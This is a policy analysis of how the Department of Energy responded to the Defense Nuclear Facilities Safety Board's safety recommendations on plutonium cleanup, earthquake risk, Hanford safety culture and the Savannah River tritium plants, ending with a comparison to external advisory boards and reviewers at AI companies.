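Even a deadly accident does not guarantee action on safety recommendations. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on the urgent recommendations that NTSB issued in March. NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report. Six months later, according to NTSB, its chair said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps.

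The rate of about 82% therefore indicates roughly how often a respected adviser gets an acceptable reply. Judging the Board by it would be unfair, and a higher rate would not prove that the Board has more influence.

### Leftover plutonium: Recommendations 94-1 and 2000-1

When the United States stopped producing nuclear weapons in the late 1980s, it left material throughout the production line, including plutonium in ageing tanks, pipes and plastic bottles. Plutonium in contact with plastic can give off hydrogen and form compounds that catch fire. Tanks at Savannah River held tens of thousands of gallons of radioactive solutions, and if an earthquake broke them, the building would be practically impossible to clean. At Hanford, hundreds of tons of corroding reactor fuel lay near the Columbia River in a pool that had already leaked several times. DNFSB's *Recommendation 94-1 to the Secretary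 of Energy* (1994) warned that imminent hazards could arise within two to three years.

The Board asked the Department to convert the materials it listed to safer forms within those two to three years. It suggested bringing all plutonium metal and oxide up to a new storage standard within about eight years. Because it named particular tanks, pools and groups of containers, anyone with access could later check whether the material was still there.

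The Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, accepted the recommendation in August 1994 and sent a plan the following February. The Board accepted the plan on three conditions, which the Department of Energy listed in its first progress report: a dedicated project organisation, a serious effort to find money and staff, and all plutonium metal and oxide meeting the storage standard by May 2002. The Board had no legal power to impose those conditions, but others could measure the Department against the deadline. GAO told Congress in *Department of Energy* (1998) that the Department would probably miss it.

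According to DNFSB (2000), by January 2000 Savannah River had turned about 300,000 litres of plutonium solution into metal and sealed it in about 80 welded steel cans. Most sites had repackaged the plutonium that was in contact with plastic. Rocky Flats had treated almost all its plutonium solutions, and Idaho had moved its deteriorating fuel to a better pool. The Board concluded that most of its "very immediate concerns" had eased. These results are evidence of improved safety as well as changed practice, because solid metal in a welded can is much harder to spill than liquid in an old tank.

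Much of the remaining work was late. For example, about 34,000 litres of plutonium solution were still in another building at Savannah River. According to the Board's Recommendation 2000-1, the Department had meant to stabilise it by March 2000, but did not fund the necessary equipment in fiscal 1999 and postponed the work to June 2002. The Department most often blamed delays on a lack of money, but it also gave other reasons. GAO reported that Rocky Flats had changed its treatment methods to meet a security requirement and that Hanford had suspended work after breaking safety rules. In its revised plan of December 1998, the Department attributed two delays at Hanford mainly to poor management by contractors.

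The Board responded with Recommendation 2000-1, which ranked the remaining materials by danger. The uranium solution in outdoor tanks at Savannah River came first, since freezing or evaporation could leave sediment capable of an accidental chain reaction. The Board also asked the Department to calculate its funding shortfall and report it to Congress and the President. The law already required such a report, and the Board wrote that it "does not understand why" the Department had not complied. A Secretary has an obvious reason to avoid writing one, since it would mean telling Congress that the President's budget was too small for a safety problem the Department had promised to fix.

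The Department of Energy accepted "most aspects" of the new recommendation. It maintained that it had either corrected the most urgent problems or put temporary protections in place (Department of Energy, 2000). Rocky Flats finished repackaging its remaining low-risk residues on 1 May 2002, according to *An Implementation Plan for Stabilization and Storage of Nuclear Material* (Department of Energy, 2002). In June 2007 the Department reported that it had removed the sludge from the leaking pool at Hanford.

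The Board closed Recommendation 94-1 in 2008 because Recommendation 2000-1 had superseded it, and closed 2000-1 in December 2013. By then the Department had completed 47 of 50 commitments, according to the Board's closing letter. Two of the remaining three concerned a small amount of material at Los Alamos, which NNSA had described that April as about 20 kilograms of depleted uranium and 5 kilograms of heavy radioactive elements other than plutonium. The third was to remove sludge from Hanford's pools, which a legally binding consent order also required.

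The Board deserves only part of the credit for the cleanup. Before it issued Recommendation 94-1, the Department of Energy had started moving fuel in Idaho and had drafted the storage standard. When the Department accepted the recommendation, it also pointed to a study of plutonium hazards that was already under way (Department of Energy, 1994). Rocky Flats would have had to get rid of its plutonium anyway before it could close. The Board most likely contributed by setting deadlines, asking about them for 19 years, and getting the most dangerous material handled first.

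### Safety management at every site: Recommendation 95-2

In Recommendation 95-2, the Board called for a single system for the Department and its contractors to plan dangerous work. Rules to protect the public, workers and the environment had developed separately, and contractors often ran a separate programme for each. Under the single system, people would identify a job's hazards and agree on precautions before starting, with more effort for riskier jobs. The Board also asked the Department to make this a condition of its contracts and to hire enough experts to check the results.

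The Board wrote Recommendation 95-2 partly to simplify a process that had grown out of its own earlier advice. In March 1990 it had asked the Department to identify the safety standards that applied to its plants. The Secretary accepted three months later, but the Department did not produce an acceptable plan until November 1994. The Department also made contractors justify in writing every claim that a requirement did not apply, and the Board acknowledged reports that this had taken more effort than it was worth.

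The Department of Energy (1996) accepted the main aims but refused three details. It would not model its safety plans on the Board's technical papers, use the Board's method for ranking facilities, or copy an existing order on restarting hazardous plants. It argued that a single approach would not suit such varied sites. The objection was reasonable, and the partial refusal did not stop the reform. The Board accepted the Department's plan in May 1996 and called the effort to combine its scattered safety initiatives "long overdue" (DNFSB, 1996).

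The Department adopted the new system as policy that year, under the name Integrated Safety Management, and changed its purchasing rules to require contractors to use it. The Board continued to press the Department, scheduling at least seven public meetings on the subject between September 1998 and February 2001, according to the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 95-2, Integrated Safety Management*. In 2000 the Department declared it had finished the initial work at all its sites.

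Six years later, the Board published *Integrated Safety Management* (Matthews, 2006), an unusually frank review by one of its own members of the results at NNSA's seven weapons sites. Matthews found real changes in practice. Workers routinely planned jobs formally, identified hazards and held briefings before starting. But Matthews concluded that it was "not clear" whether the sites were safer.

The rate of injuries that led to lost workdays had fallen by more than half in 12 years. But the rate before 1990 had been nearly 50% lower than in the early 1990s, so a change in how the Department counted injuries may have produced much of the apparent improvement. Serious accident investigations, enforcement actions and operational emergencies had not declined. More than 40% of reported incidents involved failures to analyse or control hazards, which were the failures the new system was supposed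 to prevent.

Better reporting or more hazardous work could have hidden an improvement in these figures, so they don't prove that the reform failed. But Matthews also interviewed people at the sites, and at some sites workers and their managers saw the system as paperwork imposed from above. Researchers and people doing unusual jobs were the most likely to work outside it. Matthews was judging an idea that the Board had promoted for a decade, which makes the unfavourable findings more credible.

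The Department's own reforms may also explain the improvements. In its 1996 reply, the Department listed three years of work on simpler directives, new contracts and better planning. Some of that work would probably have continued without the Board. Recommendation 95-2 seems to have combined these efforts into one system and made them harder to abandon, because the system became part of every contractor's obligations.

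Ten months after the review, the Board closed Recommendation 95-2, relying on a new manual, a council of safety "champions" and the Department's plan for Recommendation 2004-1, on federal oversight of dangerous operations. The original aims had not yet been met, but the Board expected them to be if the Department supported the council and carried out the plan (DNFSB 2006).

In May 2014 the Board closed 2004-1 as well, although it had not fully verified the part on federal oversight. Its chairman, Peter Winokur, mentioned recent shortcomings in oversight at Los Alamos and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014). A decade later, the Board's recommendation on transport again covered federal oversight at Los Alamos.

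### Earthquakes at the Los Alamos plutonium building: Recommendation 2009-2

The Board worried that an earthquake could start a fire in PF-4, the main plutonium building at Los Alamos, and release plutonium. It estimated that the resulting dose could be more than 100 times the Department's guideline for protecting the public, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication. This figure described how bad an accident could be, not how likely it was, but a campaign group's article, *Defense Board Identifies 100-Fold Increase in Risk of a LANL Plutonium Release* (2009), presented it as a hundredfold rise in risk.

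On 26 October 2009 the Board asked for immediate and long-term action. Its first Federal Register notice omitted the recommendation, so it had to publish another (Justia, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board November 2009*, 2009). The Secretary, Steven Chu, accepted the recommendation on 2 February 2010. His letter described "key recent and near-term actions" to make the building safer, so at least some of the work had begun before he accepted. The Department sent its implementation plan in July.

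The Board kept pressing for faster progress. In December 2010, it reminded Chu that the recommendation had stressed speed (DNFSB, 2010). According to the Department of Energy's archive, the Board gave the Department 60 days in January 2013 to report how well senior leaders thought workers and the public would be protected in an earthquake.

The Department made many upgrades to help PF-4 withstand an earthquake, and the Board closed the recommendation in January 2017. But in the closing letter the Board wrote that "significant questions remain" about whether the building was suitable for long-term use. NNSA had not finished a second seismic analysis that it had first promised in 2012. The Board also had doubts about the fire suppression system and had raised them with the Department in May 2016.

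The upgrades probably made the building safer, since each was meant to strengthen it against a known hazard, but it is hard to tell how much safer without the missing analysis. The fire suppression problem also remained after the closure, and the Board's staff were still examining the Department's reliance on that system in 2025.

NNSA had its own reasons to act, because it needed the building for plutonium work and could not easily replace it. The campaign group's article described the recommendation as the latest in a series of letters, reports and recommendations about the same danger, so the formal recommendation may have added less than its timing suggests. The recommendation did oblige the Department to produce a plan, which the Board could then use to criticise delays.

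### Safety culture at Hanford: Recommendation 2011-1

The Department is building a plant at Hanford to turn waste from the underground tanks into glass, which is easier to store safely. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager on the project, complained to the Board that he had been removed for raising technical concerns. The Board investigated and concluded in Recommendation 2011-1, issued in June 2011, that managers at both the Department and the contractor were discouraging staff from raising safety problems. It asked the Secretary to take direct charge of correcting this and to find out whether other sites had the same weakness.

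Department spokeswoman Jen Stutsman responded that the Department already had several safety programmes and was committed to encouraging a questioning attitude, according to KNKX, a public radio station. She promised to review the Board's advice closely. The Secretary accepted the recommendation that summer, and the Department's plan relied heavily on safety culture assessments and management training.

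The Department of Energy later told Congress that it had completed every action in the plan. The Board closed the recommendation on 30 July 2019 and sent the Department its own report on how effective those actions had been. The report was a sensible addition, because a manager can complete a training course and still punish the next engineer who reports a problem. The actions succeed only if people raise concerns and managers act on them, which a count of completed actions doesn't measure.

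The Board had good reason to take engineers' doubts about this plant's design seriously. Six months earlier it had issued a separate recommendation about whether the plant's mixing equipment would work. By 2019 the Department had decided to have some waste bypass the pretreatment building because of unresolved technical problems there. These problems do not prove that every complaint was right.

Any improvement in the culture could have had other causes. Tamosaitis sued, journalists covered the dispute, and the technical problems became too large for managers to ignore. Of the recommendations described here, 2011-1 has the weakest evidence that the completed actions improved safety.

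### What made action likelier

The Secretary accepted all five recommendations at least in part, and the Board eventually closed them all. But the Department achieved much more on some than on others.

| Recommendation | Secretary's answer | Time to closure | Clearest result | Weakness at closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94-1, leftover nuclear materials | Accepted | About 14 years | Safer storage of the most dangerous materials | Work continued under 2000-1 |
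| 95-2, safety management | Accepted in part | 11 years | Formal planning of hazardous work | Relied on promised reforms |
| 2000-1, remaining nuclear materials | Mostly accepted | About 14 years | 47 of 50 commitments completed | Some material still untreated |
| 2009-2, earthquake safety | Accepted | 7 years | Upgrades to the building | Seismic analysis unfinished |
| 2011-1, safety culture | Accepted | 8 years | Planned actions completed | Hard to measure effect on behaviour |

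Specific requests seem to have helped most. The Department could show that it had emptied a tank or strengthened part of a building, and the Board could check. When the Board asked for changes to management or culture, the Department could satisfy much of its plan by writing policies and holding training courses. This comparison is biased, however, because physical changes are also easier to find in the records. Recommendation 95-2 may have prevented accidents at many sites, but there is no way to count them.

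Agreement inside the Department was probably just as important. Officials had started work on leftover plutonium and on safety management before the Board made its recommendations. The Department partly rejected Recommendation 95-2, but the recommendation survived because both sides wanted much the same thing. These cases therefore show little about what the Board can do when the Department really disagrees, as it did over Recommendations 2010-1, 2019-2 and 2020-1.

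High costs slowed the work but did not always prevent it. The Department completed most of the plutonium cleanup, even though it was a huge undertaking. When money ran short, managers could use the Board's ranking of the remaining hazards to choose what to do first and defend that choice. The ranking was probably more useful to them than repeated warnings that everything was urgent.

There is surprisingly little evidence that Congress made the difference. GAO warned Congress in 1998 that the plutonium work would be late, and Congress controlled the money that the Department claimed to lack. Two years later, the Secretary still had not sent the legally required report on the shortfall. Congress may have helped in private or through the annual budget, but it did not enforce the one requirement designed to bring the problem to its attention.

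The record of the Board's persistence is clearer. It followed up with public meetings on safety management, a second recommendation on plutonium and a reporting requirement on earthquakes. This took years of work by staff who remembered what the Department had promised. When the Board stopped tracking unfinished work at Hanford, it could rely on the consent order, which, unlike the Board's advice, legally required the Department to remove the sludge.

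## Recommendations the Department rejected or left unfinished

Three recommendations show how much the Board can achieve when the Department disagrees with it. The Department refused part of Recommendation 2010-1 and all of Recommendation 2019-2. It accepted Recommendation 2020-1 with some reservations but did not finish the work.

### Defining adequate protection: Recommendation 2010-1

To decide what safety equipment a plant needs, the Department's engineers assume a severe accident in which none of that equipment works, and calculate the radiation dose, in rem, to someone at the edge of the site. An average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from all sources. If the calculated dose comes near 25 rem, the Department's standard calls for "safety class" controls, the most dependable kind. The Department uses 25 rem as a guideline for choosing controls, but in October 2010 the Board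 asked it to treat the figure as something closer to a limit.

Under Recommendation 2010-1, every plant would need enough safety-class controls to keep the dose at the boundary from approaching 25 rem. Any plant that fell short would need a formal plan to meet that requirement within a reasonable time. The Board also wanted the Department to write its standard for safety analyses into federal regulations. The standard was only a safe harbor, so a contractor could use another method with the Department's approval.

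Energy Secretary Steven Chu partly accepted the recommendation in February 2011, according to *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010-1* (2011). He agreed to clarify which parts of the standard were mandatory and to set clearer rules for approving safety documents, but he would not promise to put the standard into the regulations. He argued that the few plants above 25 rem were already safe enough because officials had reviewed their training, controls on material and other protections. He also objected to wording that seemed to make the Department base its approvals on numerical estimates of risk.

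Chu had a practical point, since an old building can't always meet a standard written for new ones, and he promised that all new plants would stay below 25 rem. The weakness in his position was that the Department judged whether the old plants' other protections were good enough, and it needed those plants to keep running.

The Board reaffirmed the recommendation in April 2011 but made it easier to accept. It said that it had not meant to demand numerical risk estimates and that working procedures could count as controls alongside equipment. A month later, Chu let his February answer stand as his final decision, but wrote that the clarifications would help the Department write a plan that satisfied both sides. The second round worked as a negotiation, although neither side formally changed its position. The Department issued a revised standard in 2014, but in 2019 it was still evaluating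 the tritium plants at Savannah River against the 1994 version.

The 2019 decision on those plants was the first time the Department completely rejected a recommendation. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020) describes the 2019 answer as a "full non-acceptance", whereas the Department had called Chu's earlier answer a "partial acceptance". Both answers led the Board to reaffirm its recommendation, and both led to a report to Congress. Campaigners often describe the 2019 decision simply as the first rejection, as in Savannah River Site Watch's *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019).

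Partial rejections are hard to count because the Board and the Department sometimes disagree about whether one has happened. In 2011 the Board thought the Department had rejected two parts of its recommendation on mixing equipment at Hanford. The Department replied that it was still deciding whether it needed data from one set of tests, and that it already had plans for the sampling the Board wanted.

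### The danger at the tritium plants: Recommendation 2019-2

Workers at Savannah River process tritium gas and load it into the reservoirs that go into warheads. Breathing the gas does little harm, because the body does not retain it. But if it burns, it turns into radioactive water vapour, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. The vapour gives a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher than the same amount of gas would, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019).

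The plants' safety documents covered explosions, dropped crane loads, and fires that spread through a whole building, including those started by an earthquake. For the worst of these accidents, the contractor had calculated a dose of up to 6,300 rem to a worker about 100 metres away. Calculations for a revised safety document put the dose above 18,000 rem. The Board's staff estimated that 750 rem from this vapour would kill about half the people exposed if they were not treated. Hundreds of people work in and around the plants, and a training building with a cafeteria stands about 300 metres away.

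The contractor classed several of these accidents as "unlikely", a category that runs from one chance in 10,000 to one in 100 each year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 0.5% at the bottom of that range (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰) and about 40% at the top (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The Board admitted that it did not have enough data to be more precise. The range is too wide to show whether the plants were safe or dangerous.

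The site had not practised for an accident on this scale. Its most demanding drills assumed doses below 5 rem, although its emergency planning documents included doses of up to 700 rem. Doctors can cut the dose from tritiated water by up to about 60% by quickly increasing the flow of fluid through a patient's body. But they must first identify who was exposed, and the Board's staff doubted that the site's equipment could screen a large group fast enough.

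The Board had been raising concerns about these plants since 1992. According to the Board, the Department usually added safety controls in response, then downgraded them some years later. In the early 1990s, for example, the contractor limited the tritium in certain tanks and installed a system to isolate tritium during an earthquake. By 1999 the Department had downgraded the improvements from that period or found them ineffective. It made new ones, and by 2011 it had downgraded those as well. The Board issued a formal recommendation partly to make the next improvements last.

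NNSA denied that its approach to safety had changed. It argued that its newer analyses considered accidents involving a whole plant, where limits on single tanks offered less protection. That may explain some of the changes, but it does not explain why the calculated doses to workers were still so high.

In June 2019 the Board asked for temporary protections, such as keeping less tritium in the buildings or fewer people near them, followed by permanent controls. It also asked the Department to check whether the site's fire and medical services, and those of the surrounding community, could cope with a large release.

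### Why the Department refused

Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of NNSA, rejected all of Recommendation 2019-2 on 10 September 2019 on behalf of the Secretary, Rick Perry, but she did not reject its aims. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019), she argued that NNSA had already finished, started or planned everything the Board wanted, so accepting the recommendation would only duplicate and slow that work. She cited a new safety analysis, a contractor's plan with 19 commitments to reduce doses to workers, about 50 emergency drills a year, and a future plant to replace the oldest building.

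The Board questioned officials at a public meeting in October, and they confirmed that some calculated doses to workers exceeded 6,000 rem. On 5 December the Board reaffirmed the recommendation, writing to the new Secretary, Dan Brouillette, that his officials "did not dispute our technical analysis" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2019).

| Department's reason for refusing | Board's reply |
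|---|---|
| The calculated doses are deliberately pessimistic | They are far above the levels at which the Department's own directives call for stronger controls |
| Work under way already meets the Board's aims | Nobody has shown that it will reduce the risk enough, and the Department has not committed itself to several of the contractor's plans |
| A new plant will replace the oldest building | It is more than a decade away, and there are no new temporary protections |
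| Training and emergency programmes protect workers | Such programmes should work alongside formally required safety controls |

The Board's claim that nobody had disputed its analysis is mostly right. The Department accepted the dose calculations but disputed what they meant. The contractor had assumed that all the tritium in several buildings would escape at ground level within 20 minutes and all turn into water vapour. In comments on the Board's draft, NNSA had cited a more realistic estimate for a full tritium fire, which put the dose more than 25 times lower.

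This is a good reason not to treat 6,300 rem as a forecast. But dividing 6,300 by 25 still gives about 250 rem, the level at which the Board's staff expected deaths to begin among untreated workers. Dividing 18,000 by 25 gives 720 rem, close to the level at which they expected half to die. The real doses could be lower still, because the estimate ignored how a large fire would carry tritium upwards, but the Department's best argument about the numbers did not eliminate the danger.

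Gordon-Hagerty gave the Secretary's final decision on 3 January 2020. She wrote that the risk to workers was "comparable to or less than other normally-accepted industrial risks", according to the Department of Energy, but gave no figures. If an accident that killed everyone nearby happened once in 10,000 years, each worker's yearly risk of death from it would be one in 10,000, about the same as the risk of a fatal accident in US construction. If it happened once in 100 years, the risk would be one in 100, which almost nobody would accept in an ordinary job. She therefore needed evidence that the true frequency was near the low end of the range.

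The Board suspected that a dispute over its jurisdiction had influenced the Department's decision. The Department was then arguing, under Order 140.1, that worker safety inside its sites was outside the Board's remit, and workers faced most of the danger in this case. At a 2018 hearing, a senior official had said that the Department might reject a tritium recommendation about worker safety. Gordon-Hagerty denied that jurisdiction had played a part. By then Congress had just settled that question in the Board's favour, so she had little to gain from raising it. The official's remark makes the suspicion reasonable, but the Department's stated reasons were enough on their own to explain a refusal.

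The Department published its final decision to reject the Board's tritium recommendation in the Federal Register on 11 June 2020, five months after making it. In its report to Congress, the Department again insisted that the dispute was about the Board's analysis (Leone, *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*, 2020). Lawmakers could question the Department about its reasons but could not use the report to force it to accept the advice (ExchangeMonitor, *Energy Dept. Again Rejects DNFSB Tritium Recommendation*, 2020).

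### What improved at the tritium plants anyway

Some protections did improve. In 2011, the year the Board complained about weakened controls, NNSA cut the amount of tritium allowed in the plants by about half. After the Department rejected the Board's recommendation, NNSA continued with its new safety analysis and put the final version into effect in October 2024. That version formally required new controls, including fire barriers, a fire damper for the storage vault, limits on combustible material in the vault, and precautions for vehicles and heavy lifts.

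The Board's staff had reviewed an earlier version in June 2020, soon after the Department approved it. The staff found some improvements but no temporary protections for workers, and concluded that the new analysis did not address the Board's main concerns, according to Savannah River Site Watch's *Safety Board Continues to Question Safety of SRS Tritium Operations* (2020).

Two of the Department's reasons for refusing then became weaker. Gordon-Hagerty had written that the replacement plant would "fundamentally improve safety", but the Department left the plant out of its fiscal 2024 budget request. NNSA later said it had moved money and staff to more urgent projects, including the plutonium plant at the same site. Gordon-Hagerty had also cited a well-trained workforce. By March 2023, many experienced workers were leaving and people new to nuclear work were replacing them, according to the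 Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023).

In a small accident in January 2022, about 1,000 curies of tritium escaped through the stack of one plant, and the building drew some of it back in, possibly exposing workers. The safety documents did not cover this possibility. NNSA told the Board that it planned no further analysis or new controls to protect the workers.

The rejection left the Board without an implementation plan to track, so in an October 2023 letter it used a reporting requirement to get some of the same information. It asked for a list of safety projects in order of priority, with their resources and completion dates, and a new report every year. The Board acknowledged in the letter that NNSA might not be able to get the calculated doses below 100 rem without building a new tritium complex, but it still thought NNSA was moving too slowly, with upgrades scheduled for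 between 2031 and 2043 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023).

That month the contractor also proposed dropping two of its nine projects for reducing doses to workers and pausing a third, and NNSA agreed (Lin, McCabe and Richardson, 2023, *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending October 27, 2023*). The contractor's reasons were that improving one stack would have required expensive changes to other systems and that one of the confinement systems would not have helped in any of the worst accidents.

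Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, sent Connery the first required annual report in March 2024, within the six months allowed. The second report, in response to the request Connery had signed, came in May 2025, about a month late. It included dates for most of the main improvements.

| Planned improvement | Position in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stronger fire barrier at the main processing plant | Expected in fiscal 2026 or 2027 |
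| Upgraded system to confine tritium after an earthquake | About 2033 |
| Similar system for other equipment in the plant | Paused, possibly 2035 |
| Replacement for the oldest plant | Fiscal 2035 |
| Earthquake-resistant sprinklers in two plants | About 2037 |
| Protection for the vault if a stack falls on it | No solution chosen |

Emergency planning had moved faster. NNSA had filled the vacancies in the plants' emergency team and held a mass casualty drill in May 2024. But the drill did not simulate more casualties than the site could handle, so it left the Board's main question about outside help unanswered.

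The third annual report was due on 4 April 2026, but Lee told Congress in July that the Department still had not sent it. It should have covered whether the new fire barrier was on schedule and the results of an inspection inside the stack planned for November 2025. The reporting requirement had partly made up for the Department's rejection of the recommendation, but only while the Department was willing to report.

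Recommendation 2019-2 probably led to few of the improvements. NNSA had started the new safety analysis and the plan to reduce doses before the Board issued it, partly because of the Board's earlier letters. The recommendation's clearest effect was on what the public knew, because the Department had to defend its position in writing. The Board could later compare that defence with what happened to the replacement plant. The Board's page on the recommendation, *Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities*, still listed it as "Open" in May 2025.

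### Accepted but unfinished: Recommendation 2020-1

In Recommendation 2020-1, the Board returned to a problem it had raised ten years earlier. It found that parts of the Department's nuclear safety rules were too vague to ensure that every plant applied them properly. The Department accepted enough of the recommendation to write an implementation plan, which gave the Board a list of specific promises with dates.

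The Department did some of the planned work. In September 2023 it sent the Board one of the plan's products (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *Letters*). Experts from the Department, industry and the Board also helped draft the plan's most important item, a new order on nuclear safety documents. The order would have turned unclear guidance into firm requirements, because orders bind the Department's own staff, and contractors whose contracts include them.

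But the Department did not issue the order. Lee told Congress in January 2026 that three major items were overdue:

- the order itself, due on 27 December 2024
- a revised standard on how officials review and approve safety documents, due the same day
- a revised standard on sorting plants by how hazardous they are, due on 8 June 2025

Other steps in the plan depended on these three items. In May 2025 the Department told the Board that it could not estimate when it would finish until it better understood the effects of internal changes. It could have proposed a revised plan but had not done so by January 2026. All three items were still outstanding in July.

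Two of the items were already late when President Trump took office in January 2025, so the change of administration can't explain the whole delay, though it probably explains why they stayed late. The Department paused its normal work on safety directives because of executive orders, but it kept changing its safety rules. In April 2026 Lee wrote that the Department was seeking widespread revisions to its nuclear safety standards and had stopped using its usual system for collecting comments on drafts. The Board therefore could not review the new changes, and the ones it had asked for remained unfinished.

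By then, the tritium plants had gained several new safety controls under a recommendation the Department had rejected, while one it had accepted had mainly produced a draft order. The comparison is a little unfair, since rules for every site take longer to agree on than a fire barrier. Still, a Secretary who accepts a recommendation and lets the plan lapse avoids having to explain a disagreement to Congress, which Gordon-Hagerty had to do.

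### The proposals for an outside regulator in the 1990s

Some critics conclude from cases like these that only a regulator with binding power would have done better. The Department once agreed that it needed one. In 1995 Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee on the question, led by John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency. That December the committee recommended putting nearly all safety at the Department's nuclear sites under outside regulators. It thought either the NRC or a restructured Board could regulate the plants, with the workplace safety agency covering ordinary hazards to workers.

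The committee's main argument was that the Department, despite years of improving its own rules, still judged its own compliance, so the public had little reason to believe the results. The committee also argued that an outside regulator would give contractors one set of enforceable rules in place of the Department's many orders and guides.

In December 1996 O'Leary chose the NRC as the Department's outside regulator and proposed transferring oversight gradually over about ten years, with the weapons plants last. She left office a month later, and her successor, Federico Peña, wanted to test the idea first. The NRC and the Department ran trials at a laboratory in Berkeley, a radiochemical plant at Oak Ridge and a fuel storage pool at Savannah River. None of these facilities made weapons, so the trials could show little about how outside regulation would work at the weapons plants, where it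 would be most contentious.

The NRC concluded that it could handle most of the issues within its existing system, but the Department decided that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption. In 1999 the next Secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan. Lawmakers were then more worried about protecting secrets than about who regulated safety. The same year, after reports of spying at Los Alamos, Congress created NNSA to run the weapons programme with more independence from the rest of the Department.

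The Board had opposed the transfer too, and its warning about delay was reasonable, because a regulator used to licensing new reactors would have had to decide what to do with dozens of old plants that did not meet its standards. The transfer also needed a new law, and its supporters never had a Secretary, the Board and the armed services committees all on their side at once.

Congress did give the NRC authority over a few plants. In March 1997 the NRC took over safety regulation at two old uranium enrichment plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, that had once supplied the weapons programme. The plants did not meet its rules, but the NRC let them operate under a plan for correcting the faults. In 1998 Congress also required the NRC to license a plant at Savannah River for turning surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. NNSA cancelled that project in 2018, before construction was complete, so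 the NRC never regulated the plant in operation. NNSA is now converting the building into the new plutonium plant, whose safety the Department regulates itself.

### What a regulator could have done in these three cases

A regulator would have made the clearest difference to Recommendation 2020-1, because it could have written the rules itself instead of waiting for the Department to issue an order. The change might still have taken years, since a regulator must usually consult the public and answer objections before changing a rule. A regulator would also have been exposed to political pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, although it is formally an independent agency.

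For Recommendation 2010-1, a regulator could have made the 25 rem guideline a limit, though it might not have wanted to. When the NRC considers a new requirement for an existing commercial reactor, it generally has to show that the gain in safety is large enough to justify the cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection. The two sides would then have had much the same argument about what adequate protection means, but someone who did not also run the plants would have settled it.

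The tritium plants are the hardest case for supporters of a regulator. No order could have produced a replacement plant quickly, and in 2025 NNSA still had no engineering solution for the danger of the stack falling. A regulator that insisted on doses below 100 rem might have had to close the plants. Because warheads need fresh tritium, most regulators would have granted an exemption instead. Binding deadlines also failed to keep Hanford's waste treatment plant on schedule. The Department agreed to a court-enforced schedule in 2010 and fell far behind, and in 2016 a federal judge gave it more time.

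But the Board had also asked for temporary protections, and binding power could have helped a great deal with those. Moving the training building's cafeteria and the people who did not need to work near the plants would have put fewer people at risk without stopping production. A regulator could have ordered such measures within months and lifted the order once permanent controls were in place. The Board could only recommend them, and a year later its staff found that the site had no plans for any such measures.

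Congress could have let the Board issue this kind of order without adopting the full licensing system that the 1995 committee proposed. The Board would have needed only a limited power to require temporary measures when the Department's own calculations showed that workers' lives were in danger, with a right of appeal to the President if the measures threatened the weapons programme. The Department would still have decided what to build and how to spend its budget, but it could not have left workers without added protection while it spent a decade or more planning improvements.

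## Advisory boards and outside reviewers at AI companies

AI companies have tried parts of the Board's arrangement, but rarely more than one or two at a time. Google and Axon appointed outside advisers without promising to respond to their advice. Meta promised to respond publicly to its advisers by a deadline. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside reviewers examine internal evidence about their models and publish conclusions, which is closer to what the Board's technical staff do than to what its members do.

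### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and shut it down a week later. The council's eight members were supposed to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions, but it closed before giving any advice, so there is no evidence of whether Google would have followed it. Two of the appointments angered Google employees, who petitioned to have them removed, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned over how Google had set up the council. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) partly blames Google's choice of members for the failure and suggests that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should usually appoint the first members.

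Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for longer. The 11 members held two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. The board published two annual reports.

In June 2022, shortly after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. Most of its ethics board had recently voted against even a limited police trial of such drones. Axon did not consult the board about the school version, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

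Axon paused the project within days. The members' vote had not stopped the company, but their resignations were harder to ignore and probably contributed to the pause, along with heavy criticism from other people. Later that year Axon set up a new advisory council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. An adviser can resign only once, but can use a right to publish objections and get an answer each time a dispute arises.

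### Whether a board's decisions should bind

Schuett and colleagues wanted to help companies avoid such failures, so they set out five things a company has to decide about its board: what it is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions are binding, and what resources it gets. Its responsibilities could include advising the directors, overseeing model releases, checking risk assessments or protecting whistleblowers.

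A board's legal structure largely determines whether its decisions can bind the company. A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract in which the company agrees to follow its decisions, and perhaps to pay a penalty if it doesn't. A committee of employees can hardly bind its employer, and management can disband it, but its members can more easily get information and understand how the company works.

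Even a contract can't force a company to obey. As Schuett and colleagues point out, the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract, which a rich company might accept to release a product on time. The contract could also let the company's directors override the board, for instance by a majority as large as the board's own. Schuett and colleagues conclude that binding boards would probably be more effective but that many companies would refuse to create one.

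The paper lists other sources of pressure for boards without binding powers: the board can publish its decisions, members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. It omits a duty on the company to answer the board, which is the main thing Congress added when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. A company might accept such a duty more readily than binding decisions, since it could still refuse the advice.

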